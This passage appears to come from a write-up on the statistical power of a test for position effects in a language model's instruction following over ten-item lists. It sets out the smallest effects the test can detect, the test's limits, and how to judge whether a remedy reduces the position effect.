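| Comparison | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|
| First position against last | about 7 points |
| Steady rise or fall across all ten positions | about 5 points from first to last |
| First five positions against last five | about 3 points |
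| One particular instruction, first against last | about 22 points |

The test would therefore detect a strong preference for one end of the list but would usually miss a gap of 2 or 3 points between two positions. It can't show which individual instructions are followed less reliably when they come late unless the effect is huge. If the model passes nearly every check, the positions can show almost no difference, and the tester needs harder instructions. The result also applies only to ten-item lists in a single prompt, and with 50 tasks it may not carry over to very different kinds of writing.

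To test a remedy, the tester can run the same 500 prompts again with one change, such as a second copy of the list, and compare the pass rates at each position with the original ones. A remedy for a position effect should help most where the rates were lowest. If every position gains equally, the change is useful but hasn't reduced the position effect.
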